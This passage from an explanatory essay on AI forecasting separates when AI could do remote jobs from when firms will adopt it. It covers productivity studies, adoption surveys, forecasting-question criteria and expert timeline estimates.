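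Narayanan could answer that nobody has seen such a worker, and that firms must plan around the AI they can buy. That is a good reason to expect today's AI to spread slowly, but a weaker one to expect the same of a system that meets the remote-worker definition, because the electrical equipment that took 40 years to yield its benefits was nothing like an employee.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a released system can do most remote jobs, then learns that few firms have given it any of those jobs after a year. They would expect this if the system lacked the ability. The table shows the probability they should then assign to the system having the ability.

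| Chance of such slow adoption if the system has the ability | Chance that it has the ability, after a slow year |
| --- | --- |
| 5%, roughly Patel's view | 5% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 95%, roughly Narayanan's view | 49% |

A year of slow adoption is nearly conclusive evidence of missing ability for someone who agrees with Patel, but someone who agrees with Narayanan learns almost nothing from it and has to rely on tests. Slow adoption becomes stronger evidence the longer it lasts, since even Narayanan wouldn't expect adoption to be this slow after 30 years. It is weakest just after a release, when people most often announce AGI. For example, we can learn very little about GPT-6 Astra's ability from three months of low adoption, but a good deal from its low AutomationBench score.

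### Amodei and Aschenbrenner on integration

Patel put his argument to Amodei in the February 2026 interview. Amodei said that the models' abilities and their spread through the economy were both growing fast and exponentially, with the spread lagging behind. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. He called this fast adoption, "but not infinitely fast".

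His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which an individual developer can set up very easily. Start-ups still adopt such products many months before a large food company does. The large company has to get approval from its lawyers and pass security and compliance checks. Its leaders have to decide that the product is worth $50 million, then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. The product is identical in both places, so missing ability can't explain the delay.

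Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, because it lets him say that demand will keep growing. But he didn't use it to claim more ability than the models had. When Patel complained about people who say we would basically have AGI if not for diffusion, Amodei replied, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI." He blamed missing ability as well as slow diffusion, saying that deployment was blocked partly because the models didn't use computers reliably enough. Even for the far more powerful AI he expects, he thought revenue might grow three- to tenfold a year, which implies a delay of years rather than decades.

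Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay predicted that much of AI's economic value would come suddenly rather than gradually. Weaker models need a lot of integration work, such as special software and redesigned jobs, while a full drop-in remote worker would need very little. Aschenbrenner expected this work to take longer than building the drop-in worker, so many firms would still be integrating older models when it arrived.

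If he is right, we can't use the slow spread of today's AI to predict how fast a remote worker would spread. A firm might even be right to wait, since an 18-month integration project is a poor investment if a system that needs no integration will be on sale in 12 months. To outsiders, that firm would look like one held back by habit.

The forecast has done only moderately well so far. Anthropic's revenue shows that weaker models were producing a lot of value well before anyone had a drop-in worker. Most of the evidence comes from coding, though, where the tools needed unusually little integration. Patel pointed out to Amodei that a codebase serves as a written memory of the project, and said he didn't know how many other jobs have one. The predicted jump could still happen in jobs where useful knowledge is spread across calls, emails and people's heads.

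### What happened when developers got the tools

Software is the best place to look for evidence because developers took up AI early and leave detailed records of their work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limits on their use, so access and management support were about as good as they get. Output was measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer.

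The researchers followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that using AI multiplied output by 1.46. However, the tools were not assigned at random, and two stricter methods give smaller average gains that could be due to chance.

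The median pull request nearly doubled in size, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, but this is only limited evidence that the code was no worse, because many faults don't lead to a reversal and human checking also declined. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

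By the end, the company was labeling about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. But writing that code is far from doing 90% of a developer's job, because people still chose what to build, reviewed much of the code and were responsible for the result. Amodei, who had predicted that AI would write 90% of code, makes the same distinction. He says people wrongly took him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

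One comparison within the company suggests missing ability. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The developers, tools and management were the same. The older code may contain more undocumented decisions, which an AI could pick up if it learned on the job. But the newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the reason.

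Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Developers who adopted every generation of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, had these gains:

| Output | Compared with no AI |
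| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues blame the human steps in between, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what the AI produces and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In a standard form of their model, if a stage of production receives x times as much material as before and people put in the same effort, its output rises by a factor of

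y = (0.75x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Even if x is unlimited, y can't exceed 1.59. Applying the formula to each of the five steps from lines of code to releases shows that unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9%. That is close to the 10% that the researchers measured for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code. Agents do better because they also take over some of the later steps.

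AI could therefore be superhuman at writing code without having much effect on finished software, so someone who looked only at releases would underestimate its coding ability. But the remote-worker definition requires the whole job, and a remote developer also reviews code, talks to customers and prepares releases. Humans may be the bottleneck because AI can't do those tasks well enough, which would be a missing ability, or because companies insist on a human even though AI can do them, which would be slow adoption. We can't tell from the GitHub data which explanation is right.

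Demirer and colleagues have the same difficulty with app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of them hasn't. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users haven't found the good ones yet.

The two studies also differ on why the gains grew. At the company, they grew as developers gained experience with AI, from about 1.5 times after three months to 2 times after nine. This could reflect diffusion, with people slowly learning to use an ability that was already there, or the better models released during the same months. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues followed people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. These users' gains didn't grow under the first two models, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. This suggests that better models mattered more than practice, at least for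 early adopters, who probably needed less practice than most people.

### What the adoption figures count

Figures for business adoption of AI in 2026 range from under a fifth to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that they measure different things. The payments company Ramp counts which of its business customers paid for an AI product that month. The US Census Bureau asks a nationwide sample of businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* charts the answers, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks them down by company size. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The trade publication TechInformed reports a survey of workers by economists at the St. Louis Fed.

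| What the figure counts | When | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| All US businesses that used AI | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses with 250 or more employees that used AI | Average to early October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Firms in four countries that use AI, according to executives | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US workers who used AI on the job | Early 2026 | 43% |
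| US work hours spent using AI | Early 2026 | 5.2% |

The figures also depend on how the question is worded. In September 2025, about 12% of the largest US companies said they used AI in "producing goods or services". The Census Bureau then began asking about any business function, and by February 2026 the figure was about 30%. Much of that rise came from the new question. In October, after an executive order, the bureau started asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, which may affect the answers again.

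None of these figures measures ability. A business counts as an adopter if one employee uses a chatbot to polish emails, and most adopters use AI for only a few things. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's more detailed questions, although only around 10% of the businesses contacted replied. Of the firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Of the firms that did replace tasks, 71% replaced only a small number.

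Employment has changed even less. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), 95.7% of businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI hadn't affected their number of employees over the past six months. Another 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over three years. They personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

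Patel would expect these numbers if the models couldn't do whole jobs. But employment measures ability only indirectly. Narayanan points out that AI came close to human quality in translation almost a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed about the same. Cheaper translation may have led people to order more of it, or the quality tests may have covered only part of a translator's job. We can't determine which from the number of translators alone.

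Differences between firms are more informative, because every firm can buy the same models. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys from the United States and Europe and found that adoption is closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage people to use AI. The mix of workers and firms in each country also explains an important share of the gaps in adoption between countries. If a well-managed firm uses AI and a similar but badly managed one doesn't, something other than the model's ability is holding the second firm back.

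This is good evidence that today's AI tools are spreading more slowly than they could, but not that they could do whole jobs. Firms that already use AI widely are better evidence of whether the tools could do that. These firms have dealt with legal concerns, system access and reluctant managers, and most still use AI to help people rather than replace them.

### Telling missing ability from slow diffusion

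The evidence suggests several signs to look for when firms aren't using AI for a job. Any of these signs can be misleading, so the last column gives a way to check each one.

| What we see | What it suggests | What else to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI fails although it has full access and the staff want it to succeed | Missing ability | Whether a human contractor could do the job with the same briefing |
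| People have to redo much of its work | Missing ability | Whether judges who don't know who did the work also find it worse |
| Results improve when a new model arrives and nothing else changes | The old model lacked an ability | Whether the tools around the model changed too |
| Similar firms differ widely in how much they use it | Slow diffusion | Whether their work is really similar |
| A law bans it | Slow diffusion | Whether the law exists because AI makes dangerous mistakes |
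| It does the whole job wherever firms give it access | Slow diffusion | Whether firms tried it only on easy jobs |

The company that He and colleagues studied had nearly ideal conditions for AI, and people still did important parts of the work. That suggests AI lacked the ability to do those parts, although the company was trying to make its developers faster and never tested whether AI could replace one. The Remote Labor Index gives clearer evidence, because no manager or lawyer could block the use of AI there, and Claude Fable 5 still failed 84% of the projects. Missing ability therefore explains more of why AI isn't doing whole remote jobs in 2026, while slow diffusion better explains why only a quarter of US businesses use AI at all.

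An experiment could separate missing ability from other causes of slow adoption in a particular job. Suppose 200 similar small firms could use the same AI bookkeeper, and only 10 let it do the whole job. Researchers choose 100 of the firms at random and offer to cover any losses, arrange the logins and pay for the onboarding that a human contractor would get. They leave the other 100 alone. After six months, independent accountants check the books without knowing who kept them.

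If the AI is doing the whole job properly at 80 of the 100 firms that got the offer and at only 5 of the others, adoption was the main obstacle. If it is doing so at only 12 of the 100, the researchers need to know why it isn't at the other 88. Firms that refused the offer provide no evidence about ability, but firms that accepted it and then had to bring back a human do, especially if many had the same reason, such as the AI repeatedly paying the wrong supplier.

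## Forecasting the ability and its adoption as two separate dates

A forecast about AI taking over remote work needs separate dates for when AI companies will build AI that can do the work and when others will adopt it. Each date needs its own forecasting question, with rules for resolving it that a stranger could apply years later.

### Writing a question that someone can resolve

Forecasters call these rules resolution criteria. *Mantic Monday*, from Scott Alexander's newsletter Astral Codex Ten, describes them as small print. Under one market's rules, Iran's supreme leader counted as out of power if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. Read literally, that rule might have covered half an hour in a stuck elevator. Such edge cases rarely matter in questions about politicians, but they matter in questions about AGI because almost every AI system of the next few years will be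 a borderline case.

Two questions on Manifold use Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker as their target. In *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether anyone will have created something that "roughly equates" to one. In *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, whose unfinished rules were discussed earlier, Daniel Reeves asks for the year. Together, the two questions include most of the clauses that a question about ability needs.

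| Clause | What the questions settle | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | Mowshowitz accepts one from any company or other organization | Whether a worker that can only write software counts |
| Share of jobs | Nothing | Reeves hasn't chosen a fraction of the remote workforce |
| Reliability | Nothing | How close "roughly equates" has to be |
| Cost | Reeves excludes an AI that is both slower and more expensive than a person | How cheap a slow AI has to be |
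| Public availability | Neither requires a public release | What would prove that an unreleased system exists |
| Judge | Mowshowitz defers to Aschenbrenner, and otherwise decides himself | When Reeves would hand the decision to someone else |
| Deadline | Reeves wants the exact year, so AGI in 2027 makes 2028 wrong | Mowshowitz's title says the end of 2027, but his rules say December 24 |

The judge can matter more than the wording. Aschenbrenner has some incentive to confirm his own prediction, so a commenter asked traders how their forecasts would change if Mowshowitz decided alone. One answered that his would fall from about 60% to about 50%, which means about a sixth of his estimate depended on the judge rather than on AI.

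Reeves bets on his own question. He promises to explain his reasoning, listen to objections and let someone else make the final decision if necessary, and he argues that vague rules do more damage than a creator who bets. That may be true, but a question can have both clear rules and a judge who hasn't bet on it. One trader withdrew because the result would depend on judgment calls.

Reeves's rules have also changed since trading began. An early version of the question on Manifold required the AI to pass a long, adversarial Turing test. A trader objected that an honest AI would fail by admitting it was an AI, and Reeves dropped the requirement. In April 2025 he proposed a new criterion, that an employer would prefer the AI to nearly anyone except a rare superstar or a very cheap, barely literate worker. A week later he turned to Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, without choosing between "competent",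 "expert" and "virtuoso". He had warned people not to trade yet, but those who did now hold bets on a different event from the one they first bet on.

Other questions share this problem. Since November 2025, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028?* has used Reeves's question as its baseline, and it resolves to "no" if his question rules out that year and every earlier one. In Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, traders disagreed about whether a drop-in remote worker has to learn continually. One suggested that the term usually means AI that can do over "50/90/99%" of remote jobs.

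Survey researchers have written tighter definitions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do each task in 2019. The tasks were those in O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, except for any that law or culture restricts to humans. This definition specifies the share of tasks, the list they come from, the human baseline and the baseline year. It counts tasks instead of jobs, and it doesn't specify who would decide whether the threshold had been met, because a survey question doesn't have to be settled.

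According to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asks its expert panel whether more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The AI must be commercially available and outperform the 90th percentile of professionals, as they performed in 2025, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert expects this by 2050. Settling the question by vote guarantees an answer, but panelists are then predicting each other's opinions as well as AI. Requiring commercial availability would also delay the date if a company kept its system to itself.

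Questions about benchmarks are the easiest to resolve. Manifold's *What will be the best Remote Labor Index score* uses the highest automation rate in official releases as of December 31, 2026, and has a rule for a successor version. With Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, the answer will be "10–20%" unless a better score appears this month. But the leaderboard still has no results for several newer models, so the correct answer could still understate what AI can do.

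Criteria that are easy to check also tend to be easier to meet. Sarma and colleagues think this probably leads prediction markets to give earlier AGI dates than surveys with broader definitions. The median date on Metaculus, whose criteria are easier to meet than many common definitions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.

Companies' predictions often need rewriting before anyone can check them. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote a more precise version of this prediction and gave it about a 6% chance of coming true. He also wished Anthropic had predicted intermediate steps, so that readers could check before the deadline whether the forecast was on track.

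A pair of questions for the remote-worker definition could read:

> The ability question is whether, by December 31, 2032, any AI system, released or not, will have been able to do at least 90% of the remote jobs on a list fixed on January 1, 2027, counted both by workers and by job types. The system must be at least as reliable as competent people when given the onboarding and review a contractor would get, and its price doesn't matter. Three named judges with no bets on the question will decide by June 30, 2034, using blind trials in a random sample of the jobs. If nobody has run such trials, they will use the public evidence and publish their reasons.

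The adoption question is whether, during 2032, AI will do at least half of the work in those jobs in the United States without people redoing it. The same judges will use a survey that asks a random sample of employers whether a person or AI did each duty in the past month.

The judges get 18 months because evidence about an unreleased system may come out late. The adoption question is about how much of the work AI does, since employment can stay level even as AI comes to do most of it. If a firm keeps its 10 bookkeepers and adds AI that does the work of 30 more, AI does three-quarters of the bookkeeping even though nobody has lost a job.

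Existing adoption forecasts measure other things. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives median forecasts that overall US employment will change by +1% by 2027, −0.5% by 2030 and −4% by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect generative AI to assist with 8% of US work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030, in a forecast that appears in Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. A person is still working during an AI-assisted hour, so even 100% wouldn't answer the adoption question above.

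### Alexander's two sets of odds

In June 2026, *My AI Opinions* gave separate odds for the ability and for the diffusion gap.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| Time from then until AI does half of them | Under 3 years | Under 10 years | No figure |

Alexander gives no 75% figure for the gap because he expects that by then other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete.

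He bases his ten-year median on the adoption of the personal computer. By his account, PCs took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. He halves that figure because AI has spread faster so far, and AI companies' revenue has grown faster than PC companies' did at the same stage. Regulation accounts for almost all of the probability he puts on a gap longer than ten years, but he notes that it has delayed even the self-driving car company Waymo by only about five years.

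The comparison is loose. PCs spread to most jobs but still needed people to operate them, so the equivalent for AI is people using it in most jobs, a much weaker condition than AI doing half of the jobs itself. That suggests a gap of more than ten years. The gap could also be shorter, because AI runs on computers that firms already own and a sufficiently capable system could do much of its own installation. Ten years is a reasonable guess, but the PC's history supports it only weakly.

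To estimate the chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by the end of 2030, we can multiply the two figures in the 25% column, taking "by 2027" to mean the end of that year:

0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, or about 6%

This assumes that the two events are independent, meaning that an early AGI is as likely as a late one to have a short diffusion gap. That may not be true. If AI arrives early because it speeds up its own development, it may soon be good enough to organize its own adoption. But an early AGI would also meet firms and regulators that had had less time to prepare. The result would be 10% if the chance of a short gap after an early AGI were 40% instead of 25%, and 2.5% if that chance were 10%. Without this assumption, Alexander's figures allow anything from 0% to 25%.

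Even with independence, 6% is a lower bound, because AI could also arrive a little later and spread faster. The next table spreads Alexander's probabilities evenly over the years between his figures, and treats any AGI arrival in 2028 or later as happening mid-year.

| When AI can do 90% of the jobs | Chance | Longest gap that still ends by 2030 | Chance of such a gap | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
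| By the end of 2027 | 25% | 3 years | 25% | 6.25% |
| 2028 | 3.6% | 2.5 years | 21% | 0.74% |
| 2029 | 3.6% | 1.5 years | 12.5% | 0.45% |
| 2030 | 3.6% | 6 months | 4% | 0.15% |

The total is 7.6%, which is still slightly too low, since an AGI that arrived before the end of 2027 would have more than three years to spread. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs before it can do 90% of them, which would make the diffusion gap negative. This could happen if a system could do 60% of the jobs and firms adopted it quickly.

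A median AGI date of 2034 and a median gap of 10 years don't imply a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by 2044. Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2034 or 2050, and the gap is equally likely to be 2, 10 or 30 years. Of the nine equally likely combinations, only four end by 2044, and the median is 2052, because long delays in either stage push the total back further than short ones bring it forward.

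In Alexander's most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI automates more than half of jobs by the late 2030s. This is consistent with a median date of 2044, because the single most likely scenario can come well before the median.

A better method is to ask the forecaster how long the gap would be under different conditions, for example if AGI arrives by 2027 and if it arrives after 2040. The forecaster then judges whether the gap depends on the arrival date, instead of assuming the two are independent. That judgment would also have to allow for AI improving during the gap. Alexander gives even odds that AI will surpass the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI, so firms adopting AI near the end of a ten-year gap could well be adopting a much stronger system than the first AGI.

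### The 69 years in the expert survey

The survey dates of 2047 and 2116 that Aguilera Briones cites look like a forecast of a very long diffusion gap. They come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, who in late 2023 surveyed 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues. Different groups answered the two main questions:

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
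| --- | --- | --- |
| What machines can do | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Number of answers | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance | 2047 | 2116 |

Both definitions in the questionnaire include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", and the one for labor counts an occupation once machines "could be built" to do it. So the 69 years are not the experts' estimate of how long adoption takes, even though Sarma and colleagues write in their summary that full automation of labor requires economic deployment as well as capability. Later in the same RAND report, they give the 69 years as an example of a framing effect, in which people answer differently because of how a question is put.

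Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the difference, which was over 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys as well. They suggest several possibilities:

- Before the labor question, people estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.
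- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People may have included physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks.
- Some may have read adoption into the labor question despite the instruction.

So respondents may have accidentally included a little time for diffusion in the 69 years, but nobody can say how much. The form of the question also strongly affected the survey's answers. The 50% date for machine intelligence was 17 years away when researchers named the year for a given probability, but 34 years away when others gave probabilities for fixed years.

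The 2116 figure is fragile for another reason. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, and the average curve reaches 50% in 2116. Some people answered about fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The last of these would be 2073, so anything later for those people depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The 10% dates rely less on distant years, and they are only ten years apart.

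The answers are also old. The same researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about three years after they answered. That is a good reason not to use their dates for whole occupations as current expert opinion, though it doesn't show that those dates are equally far off.

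### Forecasts for other targets

*AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, compares three forecasts of when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of that time. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years (2027), Cotra gave 13 years (2036), and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40 years (2063). Since all three were forecasting ability, slow adoption can't directly explain the 36 years between the shortest and longest forecasts.

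Most of that difference came from Erdil's doubt about a forecasting method, which explains his late median better than any particular obstacle does. He gave a 50% chance that models like Davidson's, which predict progress from the growth of computing power, captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have roughly agreed with Cotra. If the models were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI and assumed it would take much longer.

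Kokotajlo and Cotra both used such models but disagreed about how much computing power AGI needed. Cotra also noted that the AI products of 2023 were about as good as she had once pictured for 2021, which she took as a sign that making AI work in practice is slow and laborious. Kokotajlo agreed about the products but thought AI companies could use the same abilities internally much sooner. All three said they would shorten their forecasts substantially if AI got much better at transferring skills, for example by learning one kind of video game and quickly picking up another. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 look a lot like this kind of transfer.

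Kokotajlo now forecasts with the AI Futures Project, which uses a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher would let the company make the same choice about its human researchers, even if it could otherwise employ the best in the world. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, would match or beat the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.

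In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the median for an Automated Coder in mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for his colleague Eli Lifland. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved the dates slightly earlier in August and added a simple way to estimate them. They define uplift as how many times faster AI makes an AI company's engineers, and assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u now and U for an Automated Coder, and the excess doubles every d months, the wait in months is

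d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. These give a wait of 21 months, until about May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.2, the wait would be 33 months, so even a large mistake about today's tools moves the date by only a year. A mistake about the doubling time matters more, because a doubling time of ten months would double the wait.

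A commenter told the AI Futures Project that people who disagreed about whether AI had reached the milestone would have no way to settle it, because no company actually has to choose between its engineers and its AI. Another suggested defining the milestone as the point when spending on AI reaches some fraction of payroll. That is much easier to check, but it measures what companies buy rather than what AI can do. One of the forecasters accepted the criticism and replied that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

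The latest update, from November 2026, is a much bigger change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone raises the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, the chance of that much acceleration by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model. They now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

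The forecasters wrote the update quickly and warn that it may contain modeling errors. The update also relies heavily on one estimate about one company, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate unsurprising for that estimate. The forecast also assumes that companies and governments won't deliberately slow AI down substantially. If they do, TED-AI could arrive years later even if the forecasters judged the technology correctly. People who forecast ability should therefore state whether they are predicting what will exist or what could exist if developers went as fast as possible.

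| Forecast | Target | What it concerns | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every task | Ability | 50% by 2047 |
| *AI Timelines*, 2023 | 99% of remote jobs | Ability | Medians of 2027, 2036 and 2063 |
| *My AI Opinions*, June 2026 | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Ability | 50% by 2034 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI | Ability, without a deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
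| *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, 2026 | AGI on sale, according to most of a panel | Ability, release and recognition | Median of 2050 |
| Metaculus | US employment down 4% | An effect of adoption | Median for 2035 |

TED-AI is a harder target than Alexander's, so Alexander's should arrive first or at the same time. Yet the AI Futures Project gives TED-AI a higher chance of arriving before 2028 than the 25% Alexander gives his easier target. Alexander wrote five months earlier, which partly explains the difference. He also said he mostly deferred to the project's forecasts, especially Lifland's later dates, so the same method would now probably give a date earlier than 2034.

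### Common errors

The most common mistake is comparing dates for different thresholds. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* argued that experts are far more conservative about AGI than company leaders are, and cited a survey's 2116 date for automating all human jobs. The same survey's 2047 date is for every task, which is already stricter than most definitions of AGI. Ranking the targets by difficulty is a quick way to check whether two forecasters disagree. They do if one's date for a harder target comes before the other's date for an easier one, but they may not if it comes after.

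People also read a date for ability as a forecast about jobs. A reader of Astral Codex Ten took Alexander's 25% chance of AGI by 2027 to mean a 25% chance that employment in knowledge work would be collapsing by the end of that year. The reader offered to pay Alexander $3,000 if it was and collect $1,000 if it wasn't, which would be fair odds for a 25% chance. But a collapse by then would require AGI followed by almost immediate adoption. With the even spread used above, Alexander's figures imply less than a 2% chance that AI will do half of knowledge work by the end of 2027, so Alexander would lose about $940 on average by accepting the bet.

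Newspapers make a related mistake when they report a probability as a firm prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects articles in the Guardian and elsewhere that implied the forecasters had been confident of a particular milestone in 2027. A median of 2028 means the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come after 2028 as before it.

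The last error is to use evidence about what AI does to settle a question about what it could do. Manifold's *Will AI automate all remote jobs* makes this almost unavoidable. For a "yes" by January 1, 2027, AI must have fully automated every remote job that doesn't legally need a human, the systems must be on sale and deployed at scale, and people must no longer be needed. One commenter asked which of these conditions decides the result, and what happens if AI could do the jobs but firms haven't had time to set it up. The rules don't specify either. A "no" could therefore mean that AI can't do the work, or that it can but went on sale in December, too late for firms to deploy it at scale.

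Evidence of adoption can still help forecast ability. The AI Futures Project extrapolates AI companies' revenue as one of three ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, and got nearly the same date from it as from coding uplift and time horizons. The forecasters give revenue less weight than uplift because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. A judge deciding whether AI has reached the milestone shouldn't use revenue if the system can be tested.
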